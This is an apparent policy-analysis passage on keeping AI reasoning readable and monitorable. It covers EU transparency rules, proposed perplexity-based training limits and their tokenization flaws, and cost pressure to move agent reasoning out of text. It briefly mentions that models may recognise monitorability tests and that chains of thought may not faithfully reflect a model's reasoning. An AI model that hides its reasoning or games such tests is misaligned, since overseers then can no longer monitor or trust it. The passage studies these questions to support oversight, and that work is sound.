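Existing European rules do not require readable reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be sufficiently transparent, but does not specify that they must use chains of thought to achieve this. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send its AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Constantin notes that the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A developer could supply all of these samples even if the model's reasoning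 were invisible.

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed stronger measures, which Davidmanheim quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

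OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects that between 0.70 and 0.68, models will gain further transformative capabilities and developers will become even less able to check their alignment.

Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 760. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first averages 0.76 per token and the second 0.58, which makes the second look far beyond the limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still need to use the same test text.

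Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a harder problem in December. A limit on perplexity restricts a model's initial training, so companies might respond with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from later training, which a limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's essays proposed no outside check.

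A simpler rule could ban designs that carry out long reasoning outside text. Inspectors could check a model's design without relying on how it behaves in tests. But if Astra writes less mainly because it is more capable, a design rule would not have prevented that part of the decline. A minimum monitorability score would cover that part, but would depend on tests that a model may recognise.

Readable text may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. According to 蕃新聞, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points out that current training has never aimed to make chains of thought faithful to the underlying reasoning. But Bakker and Anwar's training method made reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. A developer required to keep its models monitorable might therefore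 be able to comply without making them less capable.

Compliance could still be expensive. A design called HybridAgent, published in October 2026, moves an agent's internal reasoning out of text and reportedly cuts the cost of that reasoning by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. A company that kept its agents' reasoning in text would have to compete with others that did not. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to mandate requirements. While the practice remains voluntary, savings of that size would give developers a reason to abandon it.
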